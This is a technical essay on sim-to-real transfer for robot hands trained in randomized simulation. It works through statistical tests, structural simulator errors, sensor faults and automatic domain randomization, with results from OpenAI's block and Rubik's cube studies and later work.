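The most common failure on the real hand was dropping the block while tilting the wrist down, so the team fine-tuned a version of the policy with that wrist joint locked. The mean score barely changed in simulation, from 43.4 to 44.2, but rose from 18.8 to 26.4 on the robot. The simulated scores alone would have given little reason to choose the policy that worked better on the robot.

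The 7.6-rotation gap on the physical hand may be due to chance, since it is only about 1.1 standard errors with ten runs each and scores this scattered. The team also ran the two policies at different times, and repairs in between may have changed the hand. However, they observed that the locked version handled the block more deliberately, which makes a real improvement more plausible. Even if the improvement is real, the simulation results did not reveal it.

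### Was the real hand a typical draw?

On the typical-draw reading, the real hand's scores should look like scores from the simulator. At least 51 of 100 simulated runs reached the cap, but only one of the ten physical runs did. If each physical run were a fresh draw with a 51% chance of reaching 50 rotations, the chance of seeing one success or none would be

0.49^10 + 10 × 0.51 × 0.49^9 ≈ 0.009

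The 51% is an estimate from 100 runs. If the true rate were 41%, roughly the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, the chance would still be only 0.04. This looks like a clear rejection.

Each simulated run presumably had its own friction, masses and delays, as in training, whereas the ten physical runs all used one robot and so are ten observations of a single draw from p. If some simulated environments are much harder than others, one unlucky draw would produce ten poor runs together. The figure of 0.009 would be right only if all the environments were about equally hard, so that scores differed just through luck within each run.

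How unlucky would the draw have to be? For each environment, take the shortfall D(ξ), which is 50 minus the policy's expected score there. Its average over the simulated runs is 50 − 43.4 = 6.6, and the robot's is 50 − 18.8 = 31.2. A shortfall can't be negative, so Markov's inequality applies:

P_{ξ∼p}( D(ξ) ≥ 31.2 ) ≤ 6.6 / 31.2 ≈ 0.21

Up to 21% of the simulated environments could therefore be as bad for this policy as the real hand was. At that rate, a result this bad would not be unusual, so the published summary is consistent with the hand being a typical, if somewhat unlucky, sample from the randomized environments.

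The reported standard deviation of the simulated scores, 13.8, doesn't tighten the limit. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the share of cases at least d above the average to σ²/(σ² + d²), where σ is the standard deviation. With σ = 13.8 and d = 24.6, this gives 24%, slightly weaker than the limit from Markov's inequality.

The same inequality is much more informative about the cameras. The network that located the block had an average position error of 3.1 mm on simulated images, with a standard deviation of 1.5 mm. On 992 real samples, the average error was 9.3 mm. At most 6% of simulated environments can have an average error that large, assuming that the simulated test images varied in appearance as the training images did. For vision, the published figures therefore come close to ruling out that reality was a typical draw from the simulations. They don't fully rule it out, because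 some of the 9.3 mm comes from errors in the motion-capture measurements that the team used as the correct answer.

Andrychowicz and colleagues note that the real position errors exceeded the noise used in training. Even so, the policy averaged 15.2 rotations on the real hand with camera estimates, not far below its average of 18.8 with motion capture. The robustness reading predicts this result.

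Treating the robot as a single draw is also a simplification. *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba, 2020) reports eight deployments of one policy for turning a Rubik's cube, on three physical hands of the same kind. The hands differed in wear and calibration, and were used in two tracking set-ups. The average score ranged from 4.3 to 20.3 rotations across deployments. Even one kind of hand is therefore a small family of environments, and a policy that does well on one hand may do worse after that hand is repaired.

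### A test that would settle more

A fairer comparison is easy to design. Draw K simulated environments at random from p. In each one, keep the simulator parameters fixed and run the frozen policy several times, say ten, then take the average score. Run the policy ten times on the robot and take the average there too. If the robot is a typical draw, its average is just one of K + 1 averages that all arose in the same way, and it is no more likely than any of the others to be the worst. This gives an exact p-value:

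p-value = (1 + number of simulated environments scoring no better than the robot) / (K + 1)

A p-value (unrelated to the distribution p) is the chance of a result at least this bad if the typical-draw reading is true. With K = 99 simulated environments, three of which score as low as the robot, the p-value is 4/100 = 0.04. If twenty score that low, it is 0.21.

The Markov limit also holds for ten-run averages, so OpenAI's published figures are consistent with anywhere from none to about 21 of the 99 environments scoring as badly as the robot. The p-value could therefore be anywhere from 0.01 to about 0.22. The team could have found the actual number with little computation. Ten runs in each of 99 environments make 990 runs. Even if every run had 50 targets and took the full 80 seconds over each, that would be 1,100 hours of simulated time, or about four minutes at the speed their machines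 reached in training.

The test requires the same stopping rules in simulation and on the robot. The team must also fix the score and the number of runs in advance, and must not adjust p after seeing how the policy does on the robot. OpenAI centred many of its ranges on measurements of the real hand, so the hand is not strictly an independent draw. As with the puck-pushing arm, this probably favours the robot, so a poor rank would be stronger evidence against treating the real hand as one more sample.

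The team also needs to know what p is, and sometimes it doesn't. The simulator code for *Aero Hand Open* (2026), a low-cost tendon-driven hand, drew a random friction and mass for the cube at each reset, but a later step overwrote both values. Every policy trained with friction fixed at 0.3 and mass at 69.2 g. If the developers hadn't noticed and reported this, anyone reading the code would have thought the policies had trained on a range of frictions and masses.

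A low p-value is evidence against the claim that the robot is a typical draw from the simulated environments, but not against the claim that it lies within their range, because the robot could still match some rare and difficult setting of the simulator parameters. A high p-value confirms neither claim. If a policy reaches 50 rotations in every run, in all 99 simulated environments and on the robot, every environment ties with the robot and the p-value is 1. This can happen no matter how little the real hand resembles the simulated ones, because very different environments can easily produce the same score.

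Testing more robots would help more than running more tests on the same one. If eight hands all ranked near the bottom, bad luck would be a much less plausible explanation than if one hand ranked there after eighty tests. The hands should be built separately, though, because eight deployments of three hands aren't eight independent draws.

### DeXtreme and the four-fingered hand

The closest follow-up was NVIDIA's *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022), which trained an Allegro Hand to turn a cube to any target orientation. This hand has four fingers, with motors at the joints instead of tendons. On the real hand, the policy relied entirely on three ordinary cameras. The team compared a policy trained on hand-picked randomization ranges with one whose ranges widened automatically during training, a technique from OpenAI's later work on the Rubik's cube. They tested each policy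 on three days, with ten runs a day and no cap on the score.

| Training ranges | Simulated mean | Real mean on each day | Real mean over 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | about 35 | 14.8, 11.9, 10.0 | 12.2 |
| Widened automatically | 38.4 | 27.8, 26.6, 20.8 | 25.1 |

The two policies' simulated scores differ by about a tenth, but on the robot one did twice as well as the other. This repeats the locked-wrist result with stronger evidence, since the difference on the robot appeared on all three days and was about 2.6 standard errors. The simulated scores aren't strictly comparable, because each was measured over its own set of ranges and the automatic ranges were mostly wider.

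Handa and colleagues found that policies varied a lot on the real hand even when they were trained on identical randomization ranges and differed only in the random seed. They suspect that many policies perform alike in simulation but differently on the robot, and that training picks one of them more or less arbitrarily. They say they haven't run careful experiments on this. If they are right, simulated scores can't be used to choose which of these policies to deploy, however many simulated runs go into them.

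The better policy still scored about a third lower on the real hand than in simulation. When it also had to hold the cube at each target for ten consecutive frames, the simulated mean was 33.3 and the real mean about 19. Part of the loss must come from vision, because the policy received the cube's position from the simulator (with noise added) during simulation but had to rely on camera estimates on the robot. Part may come from the hand, because one of the wires in its thumb had a loose connection for most of the trials. None of the parameters the team randomized represents a loose wire, so it's hard to see that robot as a typical draw from p, yet the policy worked quite well on it and once managed 112 rotations in a row.

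### Hands trained in simulation since 2025

Reinforcement learning in simulation is still the main way to train robot hands to turn objects in their grip, according to Pei's (2026) survey, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*. The gap between simulated and real performance now ranges from slight to very large.

Simulated and real results nearly matched in grasping. Pei reports that RobustDexGrasp, a system from 2025, succeeded with 97.0% of about 248,000 simulated objects and 94.6% of 512 real ones. The failure rate was nearly twice as high with real objects, at 5.4% against 3.0%, but both rates are low. The 512 objects also make this a better sample of reality than most, because they vary widely in shape, weight and surface, though the test covers very little variation in the robot itself. Pei warns against comparing success rates between papers, since simulators and friction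 settings differ.

Results for in-hand turning look much worse. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space*, Casas, Teal and colleagues (2026) trained policies that can control several different hands by describing finger movements as changes in the shape of a sphere. In simulation, the policy for the LEAP hand, a cheap four-fingered design, averaged 9.8 rotations out of a maximum of 10 before its first drop. On a real LEAP hand, it averaged 2.0 over ten trials. About one in three individual attempts failed on the real hand, compared with 0.3% in simulation.

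Here the Markov calculation does count against the real hand being one more sample. The average shortfall is 0.2 in simulation and 8.0 on the real hand, so at most 2.5% of the simulated environments can be as bad as the real hand, provided that the team ran the same policy on both. OpenAI's figures were compatible with an unlucky draw because the simulated hand failed fairly often, but when a policy is almost perfect in simulation, there are very few bad environments that the real hand could have been drawn from. The result is weaker evidence about domain randomization in general, because the limit holds for any distribution, including one so narrow that nobody would expect it to cover a real hand.

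*DexSim2Real* (2026) reports averages over six dexterous tasks. With ordinary randomization, simulated and real success rates differed by 28.5 percentage points. Automatically widened ranges reduced this gap to 19.2, and the paper's own method, in which a vision-language model guides the randomization, reduced it to 8.3. Replacing the new method with ordinary randomization lowered real success by 12.4 points but widened the gap by 20.2. If both comparisons involve the same policies, and simulated success was always higher than real success, then simulated success must have been about 8 points lower under the new method. Part of the narrower gap would then come from a harder simulator, which improves predictions of real success but not the robot's performance.

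Some recent teams use simulation to compare hands as well as policies. In *ISyHand*, Richardson, Grüninger and colleagues (2025) compared their new hand with the Allegro and LEAP hands by training simulated versions of all three to turn a cube. They couldn't measure the joints of every real hand, so they gave all three the same stiffness, damping and friction, and left the contact properties at the simulator's defaults. After long training, the hands performed about equally well. Given what happened with the locked wrist, a tie like this is very weak evidence about which of the real hands would do better.

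Failures on real hands are often mundane. In *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a policy trained with randomized cube mass and friction stalled on the real LEAP hand when the cube wedged between the fingers and the palm. In the 2018 study, a corner of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have.

Other researchers no longer expect a policy trained in simulation to be enough. *SERNF* (2026) describes a policy that turns a cube with the palm facing down, so the cube falls if the fingers lose their grip. The team trained the policy in simulation with domain randomization, then continued training it on the real hand in seven rounds of 15 minutes each because of what they call a "large sim-to-real gap".

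## How does reality fall outside the envelope?

A real robot can differ from every simulated one because one of its properties lies beyond the range the engineer chose, or because the simulator lacks some mechanism the robot has. Its properties may also vary together or change during an episode, while the simulator draws them independently and holds them fixed. Its sensors may fail in ways that the simulated noise doesn't reproduce. An engineer can fix a range that is too narrow by widening it, but a missing mechanism, such as a tendon, has to be added to the simulator itself.

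### Ranges that are too narrow

Suppose a simulator has 30 parameters, and each range has a 95% chance of containing the real value. If the misses are independent, the chance that all 30 ranges contain their real values is 0.95^30, or about 21%. On average, 1.5 of the real values lie outside their ranges. With 95 parameters, as in the puck-pushing experiment, the chance that every range contains its real value falls to 0.8%. To get a 95% chance of covering all 30, the engineer would need a 99.8% chance for each. If her uncertainty about each value follows a normal distribution, she would have to make every range 1.6 times as wide.

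The 21% figure assumes that parameters miss their ranges independently. If misses tend to occur together, because one bad calibration affects many parameters, the chance of having none can be as high as 95%. A near miss may also be harmless, since a policy trained with friction up to 1.3 times nominal can probably cope with 1.35 times.

Clear published cases are rare because teams seldom measure every real value. The closest is in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's follow-up to the 2018 study. The team trained a new block-turning policy with the hand-picked ranges from 2018, although the robot had changed since then. It averaged 42.5 rotations in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The team blame the failure on not having retuned the simulator and its ranges to the new hardware. A policy trained for the same time on broader, automatically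 chosen ranges averaged 13.3 rotations on the robot. The broader training also included a new type of disturbance, and the team don't identify any parameter that was out of range, so the result suggests, but doesn't establish, that the 2018 ranges were the problem.

### Mechanisms the simulator lacks

The 2018 simulator applies torques directly to the joints and treats contacts as rigid, and both are structural errors. Each of the real hand's 20 motors pulls a pair of opposing tendons, and when a motor reverses, it has to take up the slack before the finger moves. The missing screw holes are also a structural error, because changing the friction or mass doesn't create a hole, but editing the shape of the simulated hand could fix this.

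The hand's trouble with the sphere is harder to classify. The simulation didn't randomize rolling, which amounts to a range of zero width, but Andrychowicz and colleagues also suggest that a rolling object may be more sensitive to imperfections such as the screw holes. Wider ranges would help with the first problem but not the second, and the team's brief trials don't show which was responsible.

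The clearest structural error was in the fingers. In every finger except the thumb, the two outermost joints are coupled, so one command bends both. The 2018 simulator linked them so that both moved roughly the same distance. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same series of commands to the real and simulated hands, with the fingers moving freely, and compared the joint angles. On the real hand, each joint's movement depended on the current positions of both joints, and the inner segment bent before the outer one, as in a human finger.

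A wider range can't fix this, as an idealised finger shows. Suppose the inner joint bends through its full 90° before the outer joint starts. A command for a total bend of 90° then bends the inner joint 90° and the outer joint 0°, while the old simulator bends each about 45°, which puts the fingertip in a different place. An engineer could randomize how the joints share the movement, but each simulated finger would keep the same split, such as 80/20, throughout. The real split changes from 100/0 to 0/100 when the outer joint starts, so no range of constant splits contains the real finger.

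The team gave each simulated finger an unpowered tendon running over two pulleys, like the one in the real hand. They then adjusted the simulator's settings to minimise the difference between the recorded and simulated joint angles. To measure the effect, they trained one policy in the old simulator and one in the new, and ran each ten times on the real hand with a simplified Rubik's cube:

| Simulator used for training | Mean face rotations | Median | Policy steps per rotation |
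|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 ± 2.9 | 5 | 321 |
| New tendon model and calibration | 14.3 ± 6.6 | 15.5 | 253 |

The ± figures must be standard deviations, because a standard error of 2.9 is impossible with that mean and median. The two means therefore differ by about four standard errors, too much to attribute to chance variation between runs. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the tendon. The calibration changed eight kinds of setting, including joint damping and motor strength, so better nominal values may explain part of the improvement. The team don't report a policy trained with the old joints and wider ranges, so the argument that wider ranges would have failed relies on the geometry of the finger.

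### Properties that move together or drift

The 2018 simulator drew mass, friction, damping and motor strength separately. On a real hand, wear may change several of these together. Suppose wear pushes five properties into the worst tenth of their ranges. Independent draws produce that combination once in 100,000 episodes. The worn hand is still inside the envelope, because independent draws allow every combination of values within the ranges. But the policy has trained very little on such hands, and its failures on them barely affect the average failure rate.

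A more flexible distribution can represent such links between parameters. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network called a normalizing flow to draw the parameters, and trains it to raise the policy's reward while keeping the draws varied. Any links the network learns therefore reflect what the policy can handle, which may have little to do with how real parts age.

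A parameter that changes during an episode is a more serious problem, because it can take reality outside the envelope even when every value stays within its range. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a battery, whose voltage drops under load and depends on its temperature and age. Lower voltage means less torque, so a robot that accelerates hard gets less torque than the simulator predicts just when it needs the most, and no constant motor strength can reproduce this drop.

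A constant value is a good approximation for a property that changes slowly compared with the length of an episode. This condition is harder to meet on the robot than in simulation. In the 2018 study, a simulated training episode could last at most about seven minutes, but a physical run could last over an hour, which gives the motors far longer to warm up. A policy with memory may be able to adapt to some changes. Akkaya and colleagues tested this in simulation by redrawing the physics or disabling a joint partway through a run, and they report clear signs that their policies keep learning during deployment.

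Repairs and modifications change the robot between runs. When the OpenAI team put their 2018 policy back on the hand in 2019, its average fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0. The policy was the same, but the team had since added rubber to the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist and retuned the motors' torque limits. These changes were deliberate, so the drop doesn't measure wear, but it shows that a policy that works well on one version of a robot may do poorly on the next. The team also made the tendons last longer and built a monitoring system that detected breakages as they happened. Such maintenance keeps the robot close to the simulator, but a robot outside a laboratory may not get it.

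### Sensors that fail in unexpected ways

Many simulators imitate sensor error by adding normally distributed noise of a fixed size. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, real sensor noise often depends on the robot's state, persists over time and isn't normally distributed. A depth camera, for example, loses data along the edges of objects, and its error depends on the object's distance and surface. Training with small random shifts in every pixel doesn't prepare a policy for a missing strip of data around each object. The grasping robot probably failed on the clear plastic lid because of this kind of sensor error.

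Andrychowicz and colleagues dealt with the problem partly by withholding some sensor readings from the policy. The hand's touch sensors measure the pressure of fluid in a small balloon inside each fingertip. That pressure depends on the weather, the temperature and the shape of the contact as well as the contact force, so the readings were hard to simulate. The team also withheld the joint-angle readings, because those sensors were noisy and hard to calibrate. Some of the risk remained, because the low-level controllers that moved the fingers still relied on the joint sensors.

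To simulate motion-capture faults, the team froze a fingertip marker for one second at random moments, and also froze it whenever another finger or the block came too close. A marker that falls off and stays off is effectively outside this model. With real cameras, the team found that wiping the block with a sticky cloth between trials helped, because the block picked up debris from the hand.

Newer systems simulate many more faults, but still only those that someone has thought to include. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) describes training in which depth images have missing patches, artificial occlusions and non-linear distortion, the camera shifts slightly, and joints occasionally lose torque.

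### Can noise stand in for what is missing?

The usual defence is that a simulator doesn't need every real mechanism, because random forces, delays and noise prepare the policy for whatever is missing. The main evidence is a 2018 experiment in which the real hand did much worse when the team left the added effects out of training. But one of those effects was a crude model of a real mechanism, tendon slack, with its size calibrated on the real hand. The team removed the slack, the delays, the random pushes and the other effects all at once, so the result doesn't show how much the generic noise contributed.

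Consider what such noise has to imitate. Let s_t be the state of the hand and block at step t, a_t the action, and f the simulator's prediction under the best available setting ξ. Then

real system: s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, ξ) + e(s_t, a_t)

simulator with noise: s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, ξ) + w_t

Here e is the structural error and w_t is random noise that doesn't depend on the state. Noise is a reasonable substitute for e if e is small compared with w_t, has no consistent direction, and leaves the policy time to observe the result and correct it. Slight roughness on the palm might meet these conditions. A policy trained with random pushes will tend to keep the block away from the edge, and that margin also helps against other small disturbances.

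Random noise imitates e poorly when e has the same direction every time the robot returns to the same state. The outer joint of the real finger always lags when the finger is nearly straight and always moves more later on. If the simulated noise has an even chance of the right sign at each step, it has a 1 in 4,096 chance of imitating the lag for one second (12 steps) and less than a 1 in 10^36 chance of imitating it for ten seconds. Without correction, a constant error b also adds up to Tb after T steps, whereas independent noise of standard deviation σ typically adds up to only σ√T.

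Training with noise may not even teach the policy to correct a consistent error. A standard result in control theory is that, for a linear system with a fully observed state, a quadratic cost and additive noise that averages zero, the best controller is the same with or without the noise. Training with that noise would therefore not prepare the controller for a bias. Robot hands aren't linear, and the penalty for dropping a block isn't quadratic, so noise does change what their policies learn. It probably makes them more cautious, but it gives them no information about the lag in the outer joint.

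Lasting disturbances are more useful because a policy with memory can detect them and compensate. The random forces in the 2018 simulator faded by 1% per step, so a push took over five seconds to lose half its strength. Such forces may cover a roughly constant offset, but not an error that reverses as the finger bends.

Akkaya and colleagues recognised that automatic randomization can't vary an effect that nobody has modelled. They added a small neural network with random weights, which takes the current positions of the fingertips and cube and outputs a disturbance. One form of it alters the policy's action:

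a = (1 − α) a_policy + α a_random

The number α sets the strength of the disturbance. The simulator draws new weights for each episode and keeps them fixed, so the disturbance depends on the state and is consistent enough for the policy to learn during the episode. This answers much of the objection to plain noise. The disturbance still can't reproduce effects that depend on history, such as a motor heating up, because the network's output depends only on the current positions. A random network is also very unlikely to match the real error closely, so any benefit must come from general practice at adapting. The team found that random networks worked better than disturbances trained to defeat the policy, but the comparison they report is for transfer between simulators. Their final system used the new tendon model as well as random disturbances.

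### Detecting a departure without labels

The comparison that exposed the coupled joints needed only commands and joint angles. Nobody had to label a run as a success or failure. In general, an engineer can record the real joint angles q_t over T steps, replay the same commands in simulation to get q_t(ξ), and look for the setting that fits best:

ε = min over ξ of √( (1/T) Σ_t | q_t − q_t(ξ) |² )

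If ε is no larger than the sensor error but the best ξ lies outside the ranges, the ranges are too narrow. If ε stays well above the sensor error, the simulator probably has a structural error, although the search may have missed a better setting. Plotting the remaining differences against joint angle and time can show whether the error depends on the robot's state or drifts. Aljalbout and colleagues say fitting parameters may not work when the simulator's basic assumptions are wrong. They recommend learned residual models, which use recorded differences between simulation and reality to correct the simulator's output.

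Matching the motion of freely moving fingers doesn't show that a simulator models contact accurately. Contact is also harder to test by replay, because a tiny difference in where a finger touches the block can send the block somewhere very different, even with the right parameters. Short replays that each start from a recorded real state reduce this problem.

For camera images, Leibovich and colleagues check whether real images differ from those in a policy's training environments. They run the policy in those environments and record the activations of one layer, the numbers it produces for each image. They fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to these activations. Then they feed real images into the same network and calculate the average log-likelihood of the resulting activations under this mixture. A low value means that the real images differ from the training images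 in ways that affect the layer's activations. They rescale this value and the policy's simulated score to run from 0 to 1 across all the candidate policies, and multiply the two.

The test covered 60 policies for lifting a small cube, trained with 20 kinds of visual randomization. Each policy made 49 real grasps in each of two evaluations. The two real rankings agreed closely (rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98), so they provide a reliable standard. The detector needed as few as 64 unlabelled real images. Across 225 combinations of settings, the combined score ranked the policies better than simulated scores alone in 87% of cases, and better than the detector alone in 86%.

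Adding the detector improved the rank correlation by 53% on average when the simulated test had no randomization, but by only 5% when it had heavy randomization, so the heavily randomized test already contained most of the useful information.

This method ranks policies but doesn't test whether reality lies inside the envelope. Because of the rescaling, the policy with the highest likelihood always gets a 1, even if the real images are far outside the training distribution for all 60. The likelihoods are also hard to compare between networks. Halving all the activations in a layer of 100 units raises the log-likelihood by 100 × ln 2, or about 69, without making the real images any more familiar. If a network ignored its camera, no image would appear unusual by this measure, which is one reason to include the simulated score. Still images also contain almost no information about friction or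 mass, and the team leaves physical randomization to future work.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer detector that uses the robot's states and actions. The team train several critics, networks that estimate future reward from a state and action, to agree on data from familiar simulated environments and disagree on data from environments with a wider range. They then measure how much the critics disagree on a small set of real data. If the disagreement is above a threshold, they widen the range of a parameter, continue training and check again. They report reliable detection in tests on standard simulated tasks and a four-legged robot.

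The theory behind the check claims too much. According to one proposition, any difference between the real and simulated parameters must change the critics' correct values, and the team infer that the critics' disagreement will reliably reveal the difference. As stated, the proposition fails for a parameter that has no effect on the task. The check also covers only which states and actions occur in the real data, and not directly what follows each action, so it can miss a change in friction until the change leads the robot into unfamiliar states.

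If the disagreement never falls below the threshold, Danesh and colleagues advise stopping, because either the randomization or the real data is inadequate. The cause could be a structural error or a small dataset that doesn't represent the robot's normal work, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

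## Does widening or refitting the ranges bring reality inside?

Engineers who suspect that a robot lies outside the simulated ranges can widen the ranges, or measure the robot and refit the ranges to it. Widening is easier because it needs no real data. OpenAI had spent months tuning its ranges by hand, and for the 2019 Rubik's cube study Akkaya and colleagues replaced that tuning with an algorithm called automatic domain randomization.

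### How the automatic method works

Training begins in a single simulated environment, calibrated on the real hand, so every range has zero width. The algorithm then moves one end of one range at a time:

1. Pick a simulator parameter at random, and pick the lower or upper end of its range.
2. Fix the parameter at that end, draw all the others from their current ranges, and run the policy for one episode.
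3. Record how many targets the policy reached. After 240 episodes at the same end, take the average.
4. If the average is at least 20, move that end outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move the end inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it alone. Then start a new count.

About half of all episodes follow these steps. In the other half, the simulator draws every parameter from its range as usual. The policy learns from both halves.

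The step of 0.02 is in internal units. For example, the algorithm varies x, and the sliding friction of the simulated Rubik's cube is its nominal value times e^x. One step from zero raises the upper limit on friction by 2%. Fifty steps raise it to 2.7 times nominal and require at least 12,000 test episodes at the upper limit alone.

The threshold for widening the ranges is fairly low. The policy must average 20 targets per episode, out of a possible 50, and a policy with the same chance of failure at every target would manage that if it failed about 4% of them. The average can also hide failures concentrated in certain environments, because a policy that reaches 40 targets in half the environments and none in the other half still passes.

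Akkaya and colleagues measure the width of the ranges by their entropy. For d parameters, each drawn evenly between a lower end L_i and an upper end H_i, the entropy is

entropy = (1/d) Σ_i ln(H_i − L_i)

Suppose mass has a range of width 1 and friction has a range of width 0.25. The entropy is (0 − 1.39)/2, or about −0.69. Doubling either range raises it to about −0.35, even if one of the parameters barely affects the policy's performance. The algorithm also widens the range of such a parameter more easily, because the policy keeps passing the test as the range grows.

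None of the four steps uses the real robot. The algorithm widens a range when the policy succeeds in simulation, so if the real friction is lower than anything the policy can handle, the range will stop short of it. Other ranges grow far beyond any real uncertainty. By the end of training on the block, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the block's width from 46 to 64 mm. The team knew the strength of gravity in their laboratory and could measure the block, so widening these ranges that far did nothing to bring reality inside the envelope. If it helped, it must have done so by making the policy more adaptable, which is the robustness reading.

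### What the real hand did as the ranges grew

The team first tested the method on the block. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand and 500 times in simulation. The simulated runs all used the hand-picked ranges from 2018, so their scores are comparable across policies.

| Training ranges | Entropy | Training time | Simulated mean | Real mean ± standard error | Real median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
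| Hand-picked | at most −0.35 | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | −0.88 | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.14 | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.13 | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.31 | much longer | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.39 | much longer | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42 |

Scores on the real robot rise as the ranges widen, but so does training time. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of one training run, and the two largest come from long runs with more computing power. The cleanest comparison is between the hand-picked ranges and the large automatic ranges, which had the same training time and settings. Their scores on the robot differ by 2.8 standard errors.

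The best policy's ten real-world scores were 50, 50, 50, 50, 43, 41, 13, 12, 6 and 5. It either did very well or failed early, so none of its scores was close to the mean of 32.

The Rubik's cube was harder to simulate. The team built the cube from 26 rigid pieces and only roughly matched its physics to a real one. A standard solver worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to carry out the moves. For the test, the hand started from a solved cube and applied one fixed scramble, which is about as hard as solving a cube scrambled that way. The full scramble takes 43 steps, 26 of them turns of a face and 17 of them flips of the whole cube. Half a scramble counts as 22 steps. Each row covers ten trials:

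| Training ranges | Entropy | Mean steps ± standard error | Half scrambles | Full scrambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | at most −0.57 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic | −0.08 | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.467 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.479 | 26.8 ± 4.9 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Automatic, XXL, cameras only | 0.479 | 12.8 ± 3.4 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

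In every row but the last, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces, and cameras located only the cube as a whole. Completing two full scrambles in ten trials is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The counts also depend heavily on where the thresholds fall. One of the best policy's trials ended at 42 steps, one short of a full scramble, and two ended at exactly 22.

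The table is weaker evidence than it seems for Akkaya and colleagues' conclusion that transfer clearly depends on entropy. The first two policies each trained for two weeks at the same scale, and the one with wider ranges managed about two more steps. The only policies that solved full scrambles had trained for months, on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience in total, while the team also changed the simulator, the network and the algorithm. The XL and XXL ranges have almost the same entropy, so width can't explain much of the nine-step gap between those two policies. That gap is only 1.4 standard errors and may be chance.

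The team also widened the visual ranges for the network that located the cube in camera images. Its average orientation error rose from 5.0° to 15.8° on simulated images, because the images became harder, but fell from 8.9° to 7.5° on real ones. A network trained without randomization had an error of only 4.0° in simulation but 129° on real images. For this network, low error in simulation reflected how easy the simulated images were and was almost useless for predicting error on real ones.

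### Adaptation during use

Akkaya and colleagues attribute the improvement to what they call emergent meta-learning. They argue that if the training environments are varied enough, a network of limited size can't memorize a solution for each one, so it has to learn to work out which environment it is in.

They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of flipping the Rubik's cube. Later flips settled at about 4 seconds each, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than the first. Part of that gain could come from an awkward starting position, so the team also erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, without moving the hand or the cube. The next flip was slower, though not as slow as the first, and the policy then recovered its speed. This is good evidence that the memory held useful information about the environment. Redrawing the physics caused more failures than erasing the memory did, perhaps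 because the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. When the team disabled a joint partway through, the policy improved over later flips but never matched a policy that had worked with the broken joint from the start.

The team also repeated the 2018 test of guessing from the policy's memory whether the block is large or small. The guesses were right 68% of the time for the policy trained on the small ranges and 83% of the time for the XL policy. Wider training may teach a policy to identify its environment better. But if the team tested each policy over its own ranges, the wider ranges contained more extreme blocks, which are easier to tell apart.

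All these tests took place in simulation, so they show adaptation to other simulations in the randomized family. The evidence from the real hand is informal. The team put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy hadn't trained on any of this, but it still managed several flips and face turns under each condition. The team didn't measure how much worse the policy did.

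### What extra width costs

Wider ranges take more computing time, which rose about thirtyfold with full randomization in the 2018 study. Starting with narrow ranges and widening them during training reduces the increase. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, the wider ranges took longer to learn, and all of them took longer than ranges that grew during training. The team suspect that on a hard enough task, a policy that starts on very wide ranges would never learn, because it would almost never succeed and so would get no useful signal.

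In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to push a box whose centre of mass was off to one side. Ten policies trained from the start on the widest ranges learned nothing useful, and the real arm failed in all 30 attempts. Policies trained with no randomization succeeded in 4 of 30. The difference could be luck, but the widest randomization did no better than none in this experiment.

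Even a policy that learns the whole family may be too cautious in the real world. When a gripper holds an object between two fingers, the force needed to stop it slipping is inversely proportional to friction. If friction can fall to 0.7 times nominal, a policy that always applies the same force must squeeze 1.4 times as hard as a nominal object requires. If friction can fall to 0.3 times nominal, the policy must squeeze 3.3 times as hard, which could crush an egg that a more narrowly trained policy would have held safely. A policy with memory can start gently and tighten when it detects a slip, as long as the object doesn't fall first.

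Tiboni and colleagues measured this trade on a simulated hopping robot. They set a minimum score for success and widened the ranges as long as the policy usually reached it. The median score fell to about that minimum, but the policy could handle a wider range of physics. Whether the trade is worthwhile for a particular robot depends on how far its physics is from the nominal values, which the training method cannot measure.

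### Harder environments or more varied ones

Some methods keep the ranges fixed and change how often training samples each part of them. Mehta and colleagues' active domain randomization searches for environments that give the current policy trouble. A group of samplers proposes randomized environments, and the policy runs in these and in a default one. A discriminator network learns to tell from the motion whether the environment was randomized or default. Each sampler gets a reward when the discriminator recognizes its environment as randomized, and an extra training term pushes the samplers apart so that they don't all converge on the same environments. The policy then trains on the environments they propose.

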